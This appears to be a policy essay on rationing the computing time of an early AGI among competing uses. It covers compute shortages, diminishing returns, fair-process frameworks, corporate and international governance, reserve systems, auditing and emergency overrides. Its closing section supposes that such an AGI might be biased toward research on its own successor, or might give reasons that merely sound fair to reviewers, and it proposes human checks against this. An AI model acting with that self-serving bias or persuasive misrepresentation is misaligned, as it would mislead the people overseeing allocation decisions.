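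Rival countries might even prefer that nobody gets a share. Piller gives the example of two competing states that would rather see a prestigious project go to neither than draw lots for it. With an early AGI, each side might reasonably fear that losing a single draw would give the other a permanent military lead. An equal division, or an agreement that neither will use copies for weapons research, would worry them less than a lottery. But withholding computing time from cancer research makes no sense, because both countries can use the cure.

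Sharing results may therefore help poorer countries more than sharing copy-hours. SURF's computer is free to researchers who publish openly, and a developer could offer free AGI time on the same condition. If American scientists used 40,000 copy-hours to find a malaria drug, Kenya could use the discovery without spending any of its own share. Kenya would still need the right to make the drug, so the condition should cover patents as well as papers. Results that could help someone build a weapon would have to be exempt.

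## How scarce the capacity will be, and where more of it stops helping

How much the rule for dividing 100,000 copies matters depends on how long the shortage lasts and how soon extra hours stop helping each use. If the developer could run a million copies by next year, most of the people the rule turned away would only have to wait. Users also lose little when they miss out on extra copies that would have done little good.

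### Building more instead

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), an essay by the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives the optimistic view. She expects revenue from better models to keep paying for further improvements, which also make AI cheaper. The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent.

Supply can also grow without more chips. Friar writes that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models, which lowered the cost of serving them by 20 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out unfamiliar games, the same Sol model scored 38.3 per cent instead of 13.3, and wrote a sixth as many tokens, when what it kept in memory was managed better. If an early AGI is as wasteful at first, its developer could get several times as much work from the same chips.

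On this view, arguing about who goes first is mostly a distraction, and for most work that isn't urgent the optimists are right. A three-month shortage in the running example involves about 218 million copy-hours. A cancer project that has to wait until the fourth month loses three months, which is short compared with the years it takes to bring a drug to patients. But even a brief shortage needs a rule for urgent work, because an attacker may reach an unpatched hospital in the second week.

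Friar writes that OpenAI's objective is to "deploy the right capacity, at the right time, against credible demand", which is not a promise to build as much as everyone could use. Her evidence of demand includes revenue and commitments from businesses as well as growth in users. A school system with no money would probably count for little, so capacity built this way would shorten the wait for paying customers first.

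She also admits that demand changes much faster than companies can build. The arrival of an early AGI could cause a sudden jump in demand before anyone had built the capacity to meet it.

### A year of shortage

Anthropic experienced this on a smaller scale in 2026. The unexpected success of Claude Code, its programming tool, left the company so short of capacity that its services often failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In late March one of its founders visited Elon Musk to ask about renting computing power, and in May Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts from Musk's company SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion. It also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being.

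Smaller companies had fewer options. Cloud providers that used to rent out clusters without a long commitment began to demand multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 per cent paid upfront. The rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year.

Even a very rich customer could not always buy as much computing capacity as it wanted. In June the Financial Times reported that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply enough capacity. The limits affected several clients and hit Meta particularly hard, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's uses of Gemini had included removing harmful content and scams. It told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of the work to its own model, Muse Spark.

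Google capped Meta's use rather than raising the price until Meta wanted less, perhaps to protect its relations with other clients. Meta's response suggests that some of its use was wasteful, and that the cap made people notice. But Meta had another model to turn to, whereas a hospital that couldn't get time on the first AGI would have nothing comparable until a rival caught up.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in mid-2026 that he expected the shortage to last through 2027 (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*). Amazon sells computing capacity, so Jassy benefits if investors believe demand is strong, but the caps on customers and the rising rents suggest the shortage was real.

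### A month of falling rents

By the end of November the news had changed, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". At a fair for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and only 23 per cent wanted to buy, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cited a broker who said a well-known AI start-up was reselling spare capacity, even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month.

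SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026) in the investor newsletter *AI*. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips.

The table compares the longer rise with the recent fall. The B200 and B300 are both Blackwell chips.

| Rent | Period in 2025–2026 | Change | Source |
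|---|---|---:|---|
| H100, one-year contract | Year to October | +60% | Hindustan Times |
| B300 | Year to November | +58% | The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* |
| B300, same index | End of October to November | −7% | The Business Times |
| B300, completed deals | Mid-October to late November | −24% | Parekh |
| H200, completed deals | Early to late November | −16% | Parekh |
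| B200, hourly rental | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% | NOWnews |

A B300 therefore still cost much more in November than a year earlier. Part of the fall also came from a new American export rule. Data centres in Asia had expected to rent their chips to Chinese companies, and when the rule made that harder, they looked for American customers. This lowers rents in the United States without a fall in world demand. Anthropic may not be reducing its total capacity either, since World Journal reports that it recently took on other spare capacity from SpaceX. It could be exchanging old chips for newer ones.

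The measurements are also rough. World Journal cites TechCrunch's observation that the main rent indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the chips were badly distributed more than unwanted. But those indexes mostly cover small cloud companies and leave out much of what the largest providers do. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median advertised rent was $3.53. The advertised rent was 29 per cent higher, a bigger difference than any of the falls in the table.

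Chips seem to have become easier to rent in November after being very hard to get for a year. Whether this lasts depends partly on new supply. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

An early AGI could quickly use up a large surplus of chips. If a tenth of the chips from 2025 and 2026 stood idle and were as good as those in the running example, they could run 330,000 more copies. Tutoring 55 million students for an hour a week would occupy all of those copies. The developer would still have to charge enough to cover the rent on the chips. Eight B300s at $7.19 each cost $57.52 an hour, and a 30 per cent fall in rents would only lower that to about $40. Few families could afford a weekly lesson at that price, even if there were no queue.

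### Cheap old models and scarce new ones

Families would benefit more from an AGI that needed fewer chips. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) distinguishes the price of a fixed level of capability, which falls sharply every year, from the cost of running the newest models. Both matter for an early AGI because its abilities will eventually become cheap, but by then users will want the next model.

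Suppose a copy needs 8 chips this year, so the developer's 800,000 chips can run 100,000 copies. Next year, better software reduces the need to 1 chip, and the same chips could run 800,000 copies. By then, though, the developer has also released a more capable model that needs 16 chips per copy. If everyone wants the new model, the developer can run only 50,000 copies, half as many as it could run of its best model this year, even though matching this year's ability now takes one-eighth as many chips.

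Prices in 2026 already varied widely between models. After its price cut, Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens, while Tunguz puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50, twice the price of the company's Opus 5. Someone who needs only what Luna can do has little reason to worry about a shortage of Fable 5. The developer of an early AGI can drop its rationing rule for a given task once a cheaper model does that task well.

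### Why cheaper AI can need more chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap power. This is now called the Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of tokens had fallen by over 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

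Whether running each copy on fewer chips eases the shortage depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose they want exactly 16.8 million copy-hours a week at $50 an hour, which is all the developer can supply. The developer then halves the number of chips each copy needs, so it can offer 33.6 million hours at $25. If buyers now want 24 million, nearly 10 million hours go unsold. If they want 47 million, the developer is more than 13 million hours short, although its capacity has doubled. A shortage appears whenever halving the price more than doubles the hours buyers want.

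Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. When a company cuts its price by accepting less profit, each token still needs as many chips, so extra use needs extra chips. This helps explain how chip rents could rise in 2026 while token prices fell.

Corporate spending gives mixed evidence about how strongly demand responds to price. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold among businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card issuer. But UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that spending then almost stopped growing for two months, after a 42 per cent jump in July, even though use kept rising. Spending picked up again by late October. None of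 these figures isolates the effect of price, because the models were also improving.

A developer could measure how demand responds to price by offering the same model to similar customers at different prices. It could also publish how many copy-hours people requested at the posted price and did not get, broken down by use. These figures would be a much better guide to the length of the shortage than chip rents are. If, six months after launch, an early AGI had no usage caps and was priced little above the cost of its chips, the argument for building more capacity would have proved right, at least for people who could pay. If caps remained after a year in which chips were easy to rent, the developer would have to explain how it was using its own chips.

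### Where the next copy does most good

While the shortage lasts, the developer should decide where each copy goes by asking how much extra good one more copy would do in each use, which economists call its marginal value. If a copy working on tutoring would do more good patching software, the developer should move it. The developer should keep moving copies until the last one in each use does the same amount of good, because further moves wouldn't help.

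Suppose again that we could measure good in a common unit. If n copies work on a use, let the good they do be

a × √n,

where a is 3 for cancer research, 2 for patching and 1 for tutoring. The square root means that the first copies help most, since they take the most promising work. One more copy adds about a ÷ (2√n). For this to be equal everywhere, n must be proportional to a², so the three uses share the copies in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. Out of 100,000 copies, cancer research gets about 64,300, patching 28,600 and tutoring 7,100.

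This split, the best one, does about 1,183 units of good. Giving all the copies to cancer research, the most important use, would do 949. Three equal shares would do 1,095, or 7 per cent less than the best split. Getting the weights somewhat wrong therefore loses little of the benefit, as long as each use can absorb the copies it receives.

### When clinical trials set the pace

Cancer research may not be able to use every available copy of an early AGI, because doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and see what happens. If, for example, trials moved so slowly that only 5,000 copies could do useful work, any more would just add to the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

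| | Cancer research | Patching | Tutoring | Good done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best split with no limit | 64,300 | 28,600 | 7,100 | 1,183 |
| Same split with the limit | 64,300, of which 59,300 add nothing | 28,600 | 7,100 | 635 |
| Best split with the limit | 5,000 | 76,000 | 19,000 | 901 |

Overlooking the limit reduces the total far more than choosing the wrong weights does. Once the developer notices the limit, it splits the other 95,000 copies between patching and tutoring in the ratio 4 to 1, and the total recovers to 901. A bottleneck in the most valuable use makes the AGI less scarce for everyone else. The last copy in patching or tutoring now adds 39 per cent less than before, so a copy-hour is also worth less.

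It also weakens the case for spending every spare dollar on data centres. If hospitals ran enough trials to keep 10,000 copies busy instead of 5,000, the total would rise from 901 to 971. To get the same gain without more trials, the developer would need about 20,000 extra copies running on 161,000 more chips, and paying for trial nurses could easily be cheaper.

Restrepo expects the market to automate every bottleneck in the long run, but an early AGI can't complete a five-year survival study in one year. Some of its computing time could go to designing trials that need fewer patients. AI research also has a bottleneck, because copies of the AGI need chips to run their experiments.

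### Evidence of such limits

Software shows the same pattern. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If writing code is about a third of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, each release takes 79 per cent as long, so developers can produce 27 per cent more of them. Even instant coding would allow only 50 per cent more, because developers would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. Each release may also contain more than it used to, so counting releases could understate the benefit.

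Writing patches may be easier than getting them installed. If hospitals can install only a hundred patches a week, the thousandth won't protect anyone until they get to it. The 76,000 copies in the table would soon reach a limit too, so some should go to tutoring or to helping hospitals test patches.

People's working hours are another limit. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes how Ramp's economists compared businesses' AI use on different days of the week. If AI worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday would have about 14 per cent of a week's use. Sunday's actual share was 9.8 per cent at the end of 2025 and fell to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most of the work. If each copy of an early AGI needed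 someone at a desk for 40 hours a week, the running example's 16.8 million copy-hours would shrink to 4 million. An early AGI should need less supervision than that, but people would still have to read its results.

Much work also gains nothing from a cleverer model. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, suggested that accounting might need a model with an IQ of 120 but get no benefit from one with an IQ of 150. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending most, because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work. This limit is good news because those companies would free the AGI's time for others.

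Extra computing time can achieve little even in mathematics, which needs no patients or nurses. In its FrontierMath Erdős runs, Epoch AI allowed up to $300 or 72 hours for each of 68 problems, and the AI solved two. Those runs cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together reportedly solved five and cost more than $220,000. If that total includes the runs capped at $300, the other three solutions cost over $66,000 each.

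The attempts may have differed in other ways, so these figures are only weak evidence of diminishing returns. They will also soon be out of date, because a stronger model might solve in an hour a problem that this one could not solve in 72. Even $66,000 might be a low price for some theorems, but the figures strengthen the case for small trial grants before full awards.

### Finding the limits early

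A developer could look for these limits in the first weeks by giving 100 of 200 similar research projects, chosen at random, ten times as many copy-hours as the rest. If the larger allowance produced only slightly more confirmed results, most of the extra time would be better used elsewhere. The developer would have to measure results people want, such as installed patches or what pupils remember a month later, because counting lines of code or drug candidates would make almost any allowance look worthwhile.

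Drug approvals take too long to show whether cancer research needs more computing time, so the developer could instead watch where unfinished work piles up. If the list of drug candidates waiting for a laboratory test doubles every month, cancer research already has too many copies of the AGI, and the next dollar should go to the laboratory.

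## Who should decide, and how the rules can be combined

A growing backlog of untested drug candidates can show that cancer research has too many copies of the AGI, but people who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about how much a child's lesson should count against a safer power grid. They might accept a decision that goes against them if they thought the procedure was fair. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that one well-known approach to rationing health care starts from the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

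### Four conditions for fair rationing

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this approach, which they called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out their four conditions.

1. Publicity: anyone can find out what the institution decided and why.
2. Relevance: the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another.
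3. Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it.
4. Enforcement: the institution or an outside regulator makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Suppose a developer refuses a charity's request for 2,000 copies to tutor refugee children. The developer explains publicly that a cheaper model teaches almost as well. The charity can then appeal with test results showing that the cheaper model makes serious mistakes in the children's language. A developer couldn't write to millions of users individually, but it could publish reasons for its general rules and explain each refusal of a large request.

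The relevance condition is the hardest to apply. *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* gives a fuller version, which requires reasons to bear on how to meet the diverse needs of a "covered population" with limited resources. A hospital knows roughly who its patients are, but a developer's population could be its customers, its country's citizens or everyone on Earth. Refusing the refugees may look reasonable if the population is the developer's customers, but indefensible if it is everyone on Earth.

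*The ethical canary* reports that critics also find the word "relevant" too vague, and that people disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Someone who wants to sell every copy-hour will consider a high bid a good reason, while someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim will not. A fair procedure therefore can't replace the argument about principles, but it excludes reasons that nobody would defend in public, such as a founder's fondness for a project, and it lets the charity correct a factual mistake.

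### A company board

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to hold the company to a purpose wider than profit. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that sells the models. The foundation's powers come partly from commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) puts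 this restriction in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Delaware's listed commitments don't cover how to divide computing time. The committee might still influence the split, for example by blocking a release until safety researchers had enough copies to test the model. Whether it could do so depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. A choice between cancer research and tutoring almost certainly isn't a safety and security issue, so the directors could also consider what shareholders would gain from it.

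The Foundation may be able to help more directly. The company must give the Foundation access to its models to advance the mission, although Delaware's list does not specify how much access. If the Foundation negotiated access to a tenth of the copies in the running example, it could distribute those 10,000 copies under its own published rules, whatever the company did with the rest.

The committee would need more staff to do this well, because part-time directors can approve an allocation policy but can't check how a company uses 16.8 million copy-hours a week. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays to model releases and met no resistance. However, the group Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee the company. The group also complained that Kolter was the only Foundation director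 who did not sit on both boards. The Foundation has since added a second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*) and does not manage daily operations (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If the board gave safety research too few copies, the trust could replace directors and hope the new ones chose differently. That is much too slow for correcting a weekly split, though it might work for a policy that lasts several years.

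The trust also shares power with others in the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public mission. A patient waiting on a research project that loses its copies of the AGI is presumably one of the people affected, but the reported structure gives that patient no way to appeal.

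Shareholders' interests may weigh more heavily now that Anthropic is a public company. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Investors would need to be much more patient if Anthropic also gave away half of an early AGI's time.

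The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds board oversight at each of the six companies that signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An independent board committee receives reports from an internal team and an outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies aim to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported.

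These committees will review whether models behave safely, for example by staying out of other people's computer systems, but they have not been told to review who gets to use the models. A committee with independent members and two separate sources of information is still a good place to start reviewing access, and a company could add a quarterly report on copy-hours to the committee's agenda without waiting for a new law.

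Enforcement is the weakest part of any company arrangement, because the people who are refused copy-hours usually have no power over the company. OpenAI is a partial exception, since Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore act for people who own no shares, at least if the company breaks a commitment it has made.

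### A government office

Governments can enforce their decisions, but the White House's trusted-partner list had no published criteria and no clear way to appeal. An office could fix both problems by publishing its criteria and hearing appeals.

The government's conflict of interest is harder to fix. If the Pentagon and a hospital network want the same 3,000 copies, an official who reports to the same president as the Pentagon would struggle to choose the hospitals. An independent agency would be more trustworthy, especially if its members had fixed terms and a law listed the reasons they could base decisions on. It could judge the government's routine requests by the same criteria as everyone else's. Setting up such an agency might take longer than the shortage lasts, so legislators would have to start before they knew whether they needed it.

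### An international body that charges its users

A national agency would still answer to only one country's voters. For a project shared between countries, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat, an international organisation founded to set up and own the global satellite communications system. Other writers had proposed as models the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought thinks Intelsat is a closer match because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. It also regards Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic importance.

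Each member's ownership share in Intelsat followed its share of use. Suppose three countries use 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a shared AGI and own the project in the same proportions. If the first country's use falls to 40 per cent and the second's rises to 40, the second buys a tenth of the project from the first. The heaviest users pay the most towards new capacity, so the project doesn't have to rely on one government's generosity.

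The same rule favours countries that can already afford a lot of computing time. Kenya would get about 690 copies if they were divided by population. If it could pay for only 50, it would own 0.05 per cent of the project and have very little say in whether to give poor countries more time. A project could correct this by setting aside some copies to divide by population before selling the rest.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that draws heavily on Intelsat. The proposal's main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it and ban the training of frontier models elsewhere. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, and the United States would hold 52 per cent.

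With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could win any vote that needed a simple majority, including one to give itself more copies. If changes to the allocation rule needed 60 per cent, it would have to persuade partners with another 8 per cent. Its partners could never change the rule without it, but the United States might refuse to join without that veto.

One reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. Sharing copy-hours is safer than sharing the model itself, because members can use the AGI without holding a file that a thief could copy. A treaty could also require published reasons for decisions and create a tribunal for appeals. But Intelsat provided only communications services, so its example doesn't help a country choose between uses as different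 as teaching a lesson and preventing a blackout.

### Splitting the copies into reserves

People who can't agree on one ranking of every use may still agree on several smaller ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed reserve systems for scarce vaccines and ventilators. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) describes how officials divide the supply into categories, each with its own priority order. One category might favour health workers and another people with dangerous medical conditions. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), written by one of the designers, recounts how the team persuaded officials and medical ethicists to support and adopt these systems during the pandemic.

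A developer could divide its 100,000 copies like this:

| Reserve | Copies | Who comes first |
|---|---:|---|
| Safety | 20,000 | Projects that safety experts rank highest |
| Public emergencies | 20,000 | Systems whose failure would harm the most people |
| Lottery | 10,000 | Winners of a random draw |
| Sale | 50,000 | The highest bidders |

Some users qualify for more than one reserve, so these percentages alone don't determine who gets the copies. Suppose a payments network and a group of public hospitals each need 20,000 copies to repair dangerous flaws. The network's failure would harm more people, so the network comes first in the emergency reserve. It can also bid $90 per copy-hour in the sale, while the hospitals can bid only $20. Also bidding in the sale are a drug company that wants 30,000 copies at $80 and an insurer that wants 20,000 at $60.

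| User | If the developer fills the emergency reserve first | If the developer fills the sale first |
|---|---|---|
| Payments network | 20,000 emergency copies | 20,000 bought copies |
| Public hospitals | None | 20,000 emergency copies |
| Drug company | 30,000 bought copies | 30,000 bought copies |
| Insurer | 20,000 bought copies | None |

Both columns use the same percentages, bids and priorities, but changing the order moves 20,000 copies from the insurer to the hospitals. Filling the emergency reserve last helps more people with emergencies, because those who can win copies elsewhere don't use it up. A developer that announced "20 per cent for emergencies" without giving the order would leave out information the hospitals badly need.

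The second column also depends on the payments network being willing to bid. If emergency copies are free, the network can stay out of the sale, wait for the emergency reserve and push the hospitals out again. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* looks for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misrepresenting what they want. Here the developer could let large companies into the emergency reserve only after users who can't afford to buy in the sale, which would give the network a good reason to bid.

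Safety needs a similar rule. If a foundation buys 5,000 copies in the sale for safety research, the developer could count them towards its 20,000 and cut its own contribution to 15,000. The foundation would then have paid for copies the developer had already promised, and safety research would gain nothing. Bought copies should therefore be added on top of the reserve.

Unused computing time can't be stored the way vaccine doses can be kept for a while in a freezer, so leaving 20,000 copies idle wastes 3.36 million copy-hours a week. When there is no emergency, the developer could sell time on the copies it holds in reserve, on condition that it can take them back within an hour. Buyers whose work can stop and restart, such as drug simulations, would probably accept this condition for a lower price.

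Next-model research has no reserve in this example, so the developer would have to bid for copies to do it. Its bid costs it only the revenue it gives up, and if it expects its capacity to double every four months, it might outbid everyone for all 50,000 copies in the sale. Limiting each buyer, including the developer, to 60 per cent of the sale would leave at least 20,000 copies for others. The reserves cover only the chips that run the AGI. Without a separate limit on chips for training and experiments, the developer could shrink every reserve by moving chips to those uses.

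### Shares with a temperature setting

Within a reserve, someone still has to turn scores into shares. Giving everything to the top scorer makes a small difference in judgement decisive, while equal shares ignore the scores. *Computable Fairness* proposes a formula between these extremes, called the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

share of user i = exp(scoreᵢ ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all users.

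Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, a name borrowed from physics. The paper uses its inverse, β = 1/T. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the highest score, and a high one makes the shares almost equal. The table applies the formula to three cancer laboratories and rounds the results.

| Rule | Laboratory A, score 3 | Laboratory B, score 2 | Laboratory C, score 1 |
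|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Temperature 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Temperature 1, with all scores doubled | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, with B applying twice | 53% | 39% in total | 7% |
| Temperature 1, with a 50% cap | 50% | 37% | 13% |

In the third row, reviewers mark out of ten instead of five. They may intend the same ranking, but the formula gives Laboratory A a much larger share, so the temperature has no fixed meaning until the reviewers fix their scale. In the fourth row, Laboratory B gains 15 percentage points by submitting its work as two projects with the same score. To prevent this kind of cheating, a developer would have to treat related applications as one.

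The proposal also includes the cap in the last row. The formula cuts any share above the limit and divides the excess among the other users. A controller then automatically raises the temperature when the largest user's share goes above a target and lowers it when the share falls below.

*Computable Fairness* tests this controller in a simulation with 1,000 users. The simulation includes a surge in demand, a temporary loss of a quarter of capacity, and a period when the top user's score rises by 6 points, which at temperature 1 multiplies that user's weight by about 400. Over ten runs, the largest share that any user reached averaged 36 per cent with the controller, compared with 47 per cent under a rule that always favoured the highest score. Both rules completed almost the same amount of work, but the average delay was 66 time steps with the controller, up from 41 under the highest-score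 rule.

That is a fairly small sacrifice to keep one user from dominating. But the simulation is simple, and it doesn't compare the controller with established methods of fair sharing. Limiting the largest share also doesn't guarantee that small users get enough computing time to be useful.

The formula takes the scores as given, so someone must first decide how a lesson compares with a cancer drug. It also ignores limits on how many copies a project can use. If cancer research has the highest of three scores but can use only 5,000 copies, temperature 1 still gives it about 67,000. The formula is much better suited to dividing a reserve among similar laboratories, once someone has checked how many copies each can use. For projects too large to split, it could set the odds in a lottery.

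### What outsiders would need to see

A developer could publish all these rules and then ignore them. To let outsiders check, it would have to record the user, purpose and reserve for every task. It could publish the total hours for each purpose every quarter, including the hours it used itself.

An auditor should first check that the log is complete. If the log contains only 15 million of the week's 16.8 million copy-hours, the auditor needs to know what happened to the other 1.8 million. Electricity records and cloud bills would help show whether the chips were idle or doing work that nobody logged.

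The auditor could then check whether the labels are correct by drawing 1,000 copy-hours at random and reading what the copies were doing. Sampling by the hour gives long tasks their proper weight. A sample of that size would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure, so if the developer reports 20 per cent for safety and the auditor finds 16 per cent, chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor would keep customers' details confidential, and the public would see only the totals.

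According to Business Standard, the White House accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Companies could therefore all report 20 per cent for safety while counting different work as safety. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on how to categorise copy-hours.

OpenAI also has to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report, including how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers and what resources it has. None is about how the company divides its compute. The group asked for specific numbers on the committee's resources so that the public could follow them from year to year, and the same reasoning applies to publishing numbers on copy-hours.

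Auditors can check the procedure as well as the totals. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* is a plan for using an audit tool to evaluate decisions by the groups that commissioned local health care in England. An auditor of an early AGI's rationing could check 50 refusals to see whether each applicant got a reason, whether the reason matched the published criteria, and what happened on appeal. If hundreds of applicants had appealed and none had won, the appeals process would probably be worthless.

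### Limiting emergency powers

Responding to an attack on several hospital networks at once could take more than the 20,000 emergency copies. Somebody should be able to override the split, but whoever has that power will be tempted to call ordinary shortages emergencies.

One safeguard is to limit how much an override can take and for how long. For example, an override could move up to 20,000 copies from the sale for seven days. An official would have to request it, and someone who would not use the copies, such as a judge or an independent director, would have to agree that the threat met a published definition. An extension would need a new decision, with a limit of perhaps 28 days a year. If an attack left no time for a second signature, the official could act alone for the first 24 hours.

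The buyers who lost hours should get them back. A full week's override takes 3.36 million copy-hours from the sale. The developer could repay them by giving the buyers 5,000 copies from the emergency reserve for four weeks after the attack ends, if no new emergency arises. Because repayment would leave fewer copies for the next emergency, it would make officials think about what they give up with each override.

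Within a month, the developer should publish how many copies were moved and for what general purpose, even if details of the attack stay secret. Any override should also leave in place the copies already repairing critical systems, because moving them could cause another emergency.

### Asking the AGI

An early AGI might be very good at some of this work. At one copy-hour each, it could assess the 16,000 research proposals from the earlier example with about 0.1 per cent of one week's capacity, while human panels would need thousands of reviewers. The AGI could also look for bottlenecks across many fields and predict which projects would benefit from more copies.

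People can test predictions like these. If the AGI gives each of 100 small projects a 20 per cent chance of success, about 20 should succeed. Reviewers can also give it the same proposal under two different applicants' names, or put the proposals in a different order. If its ranking changes much, they shouldn't rely on it.

They can't use the same test for the AGI's advice on how to weigh tutoring against cancer research, because no later result will show whether the weights were right. Training could also have given the AGI a bias that nobody has noticed, perhaps towards research on its own successor. And if its developer trained it on people's approval, it may have learned to give reasons that sound fair to reviewers, which would make the relevance condition easy to satisfy and much less useful.

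The AGI should therefore estimate what each split would achieve, and people should choose between the splits. They could get a second set of estimates from another company's model and publish both. If the estimates differed on how many copies cancer research could use, a small trial could show which was more accurate. If the estimates matched but people still disagreed about which split was better, the people responsible would have to choose and give their own reasons.
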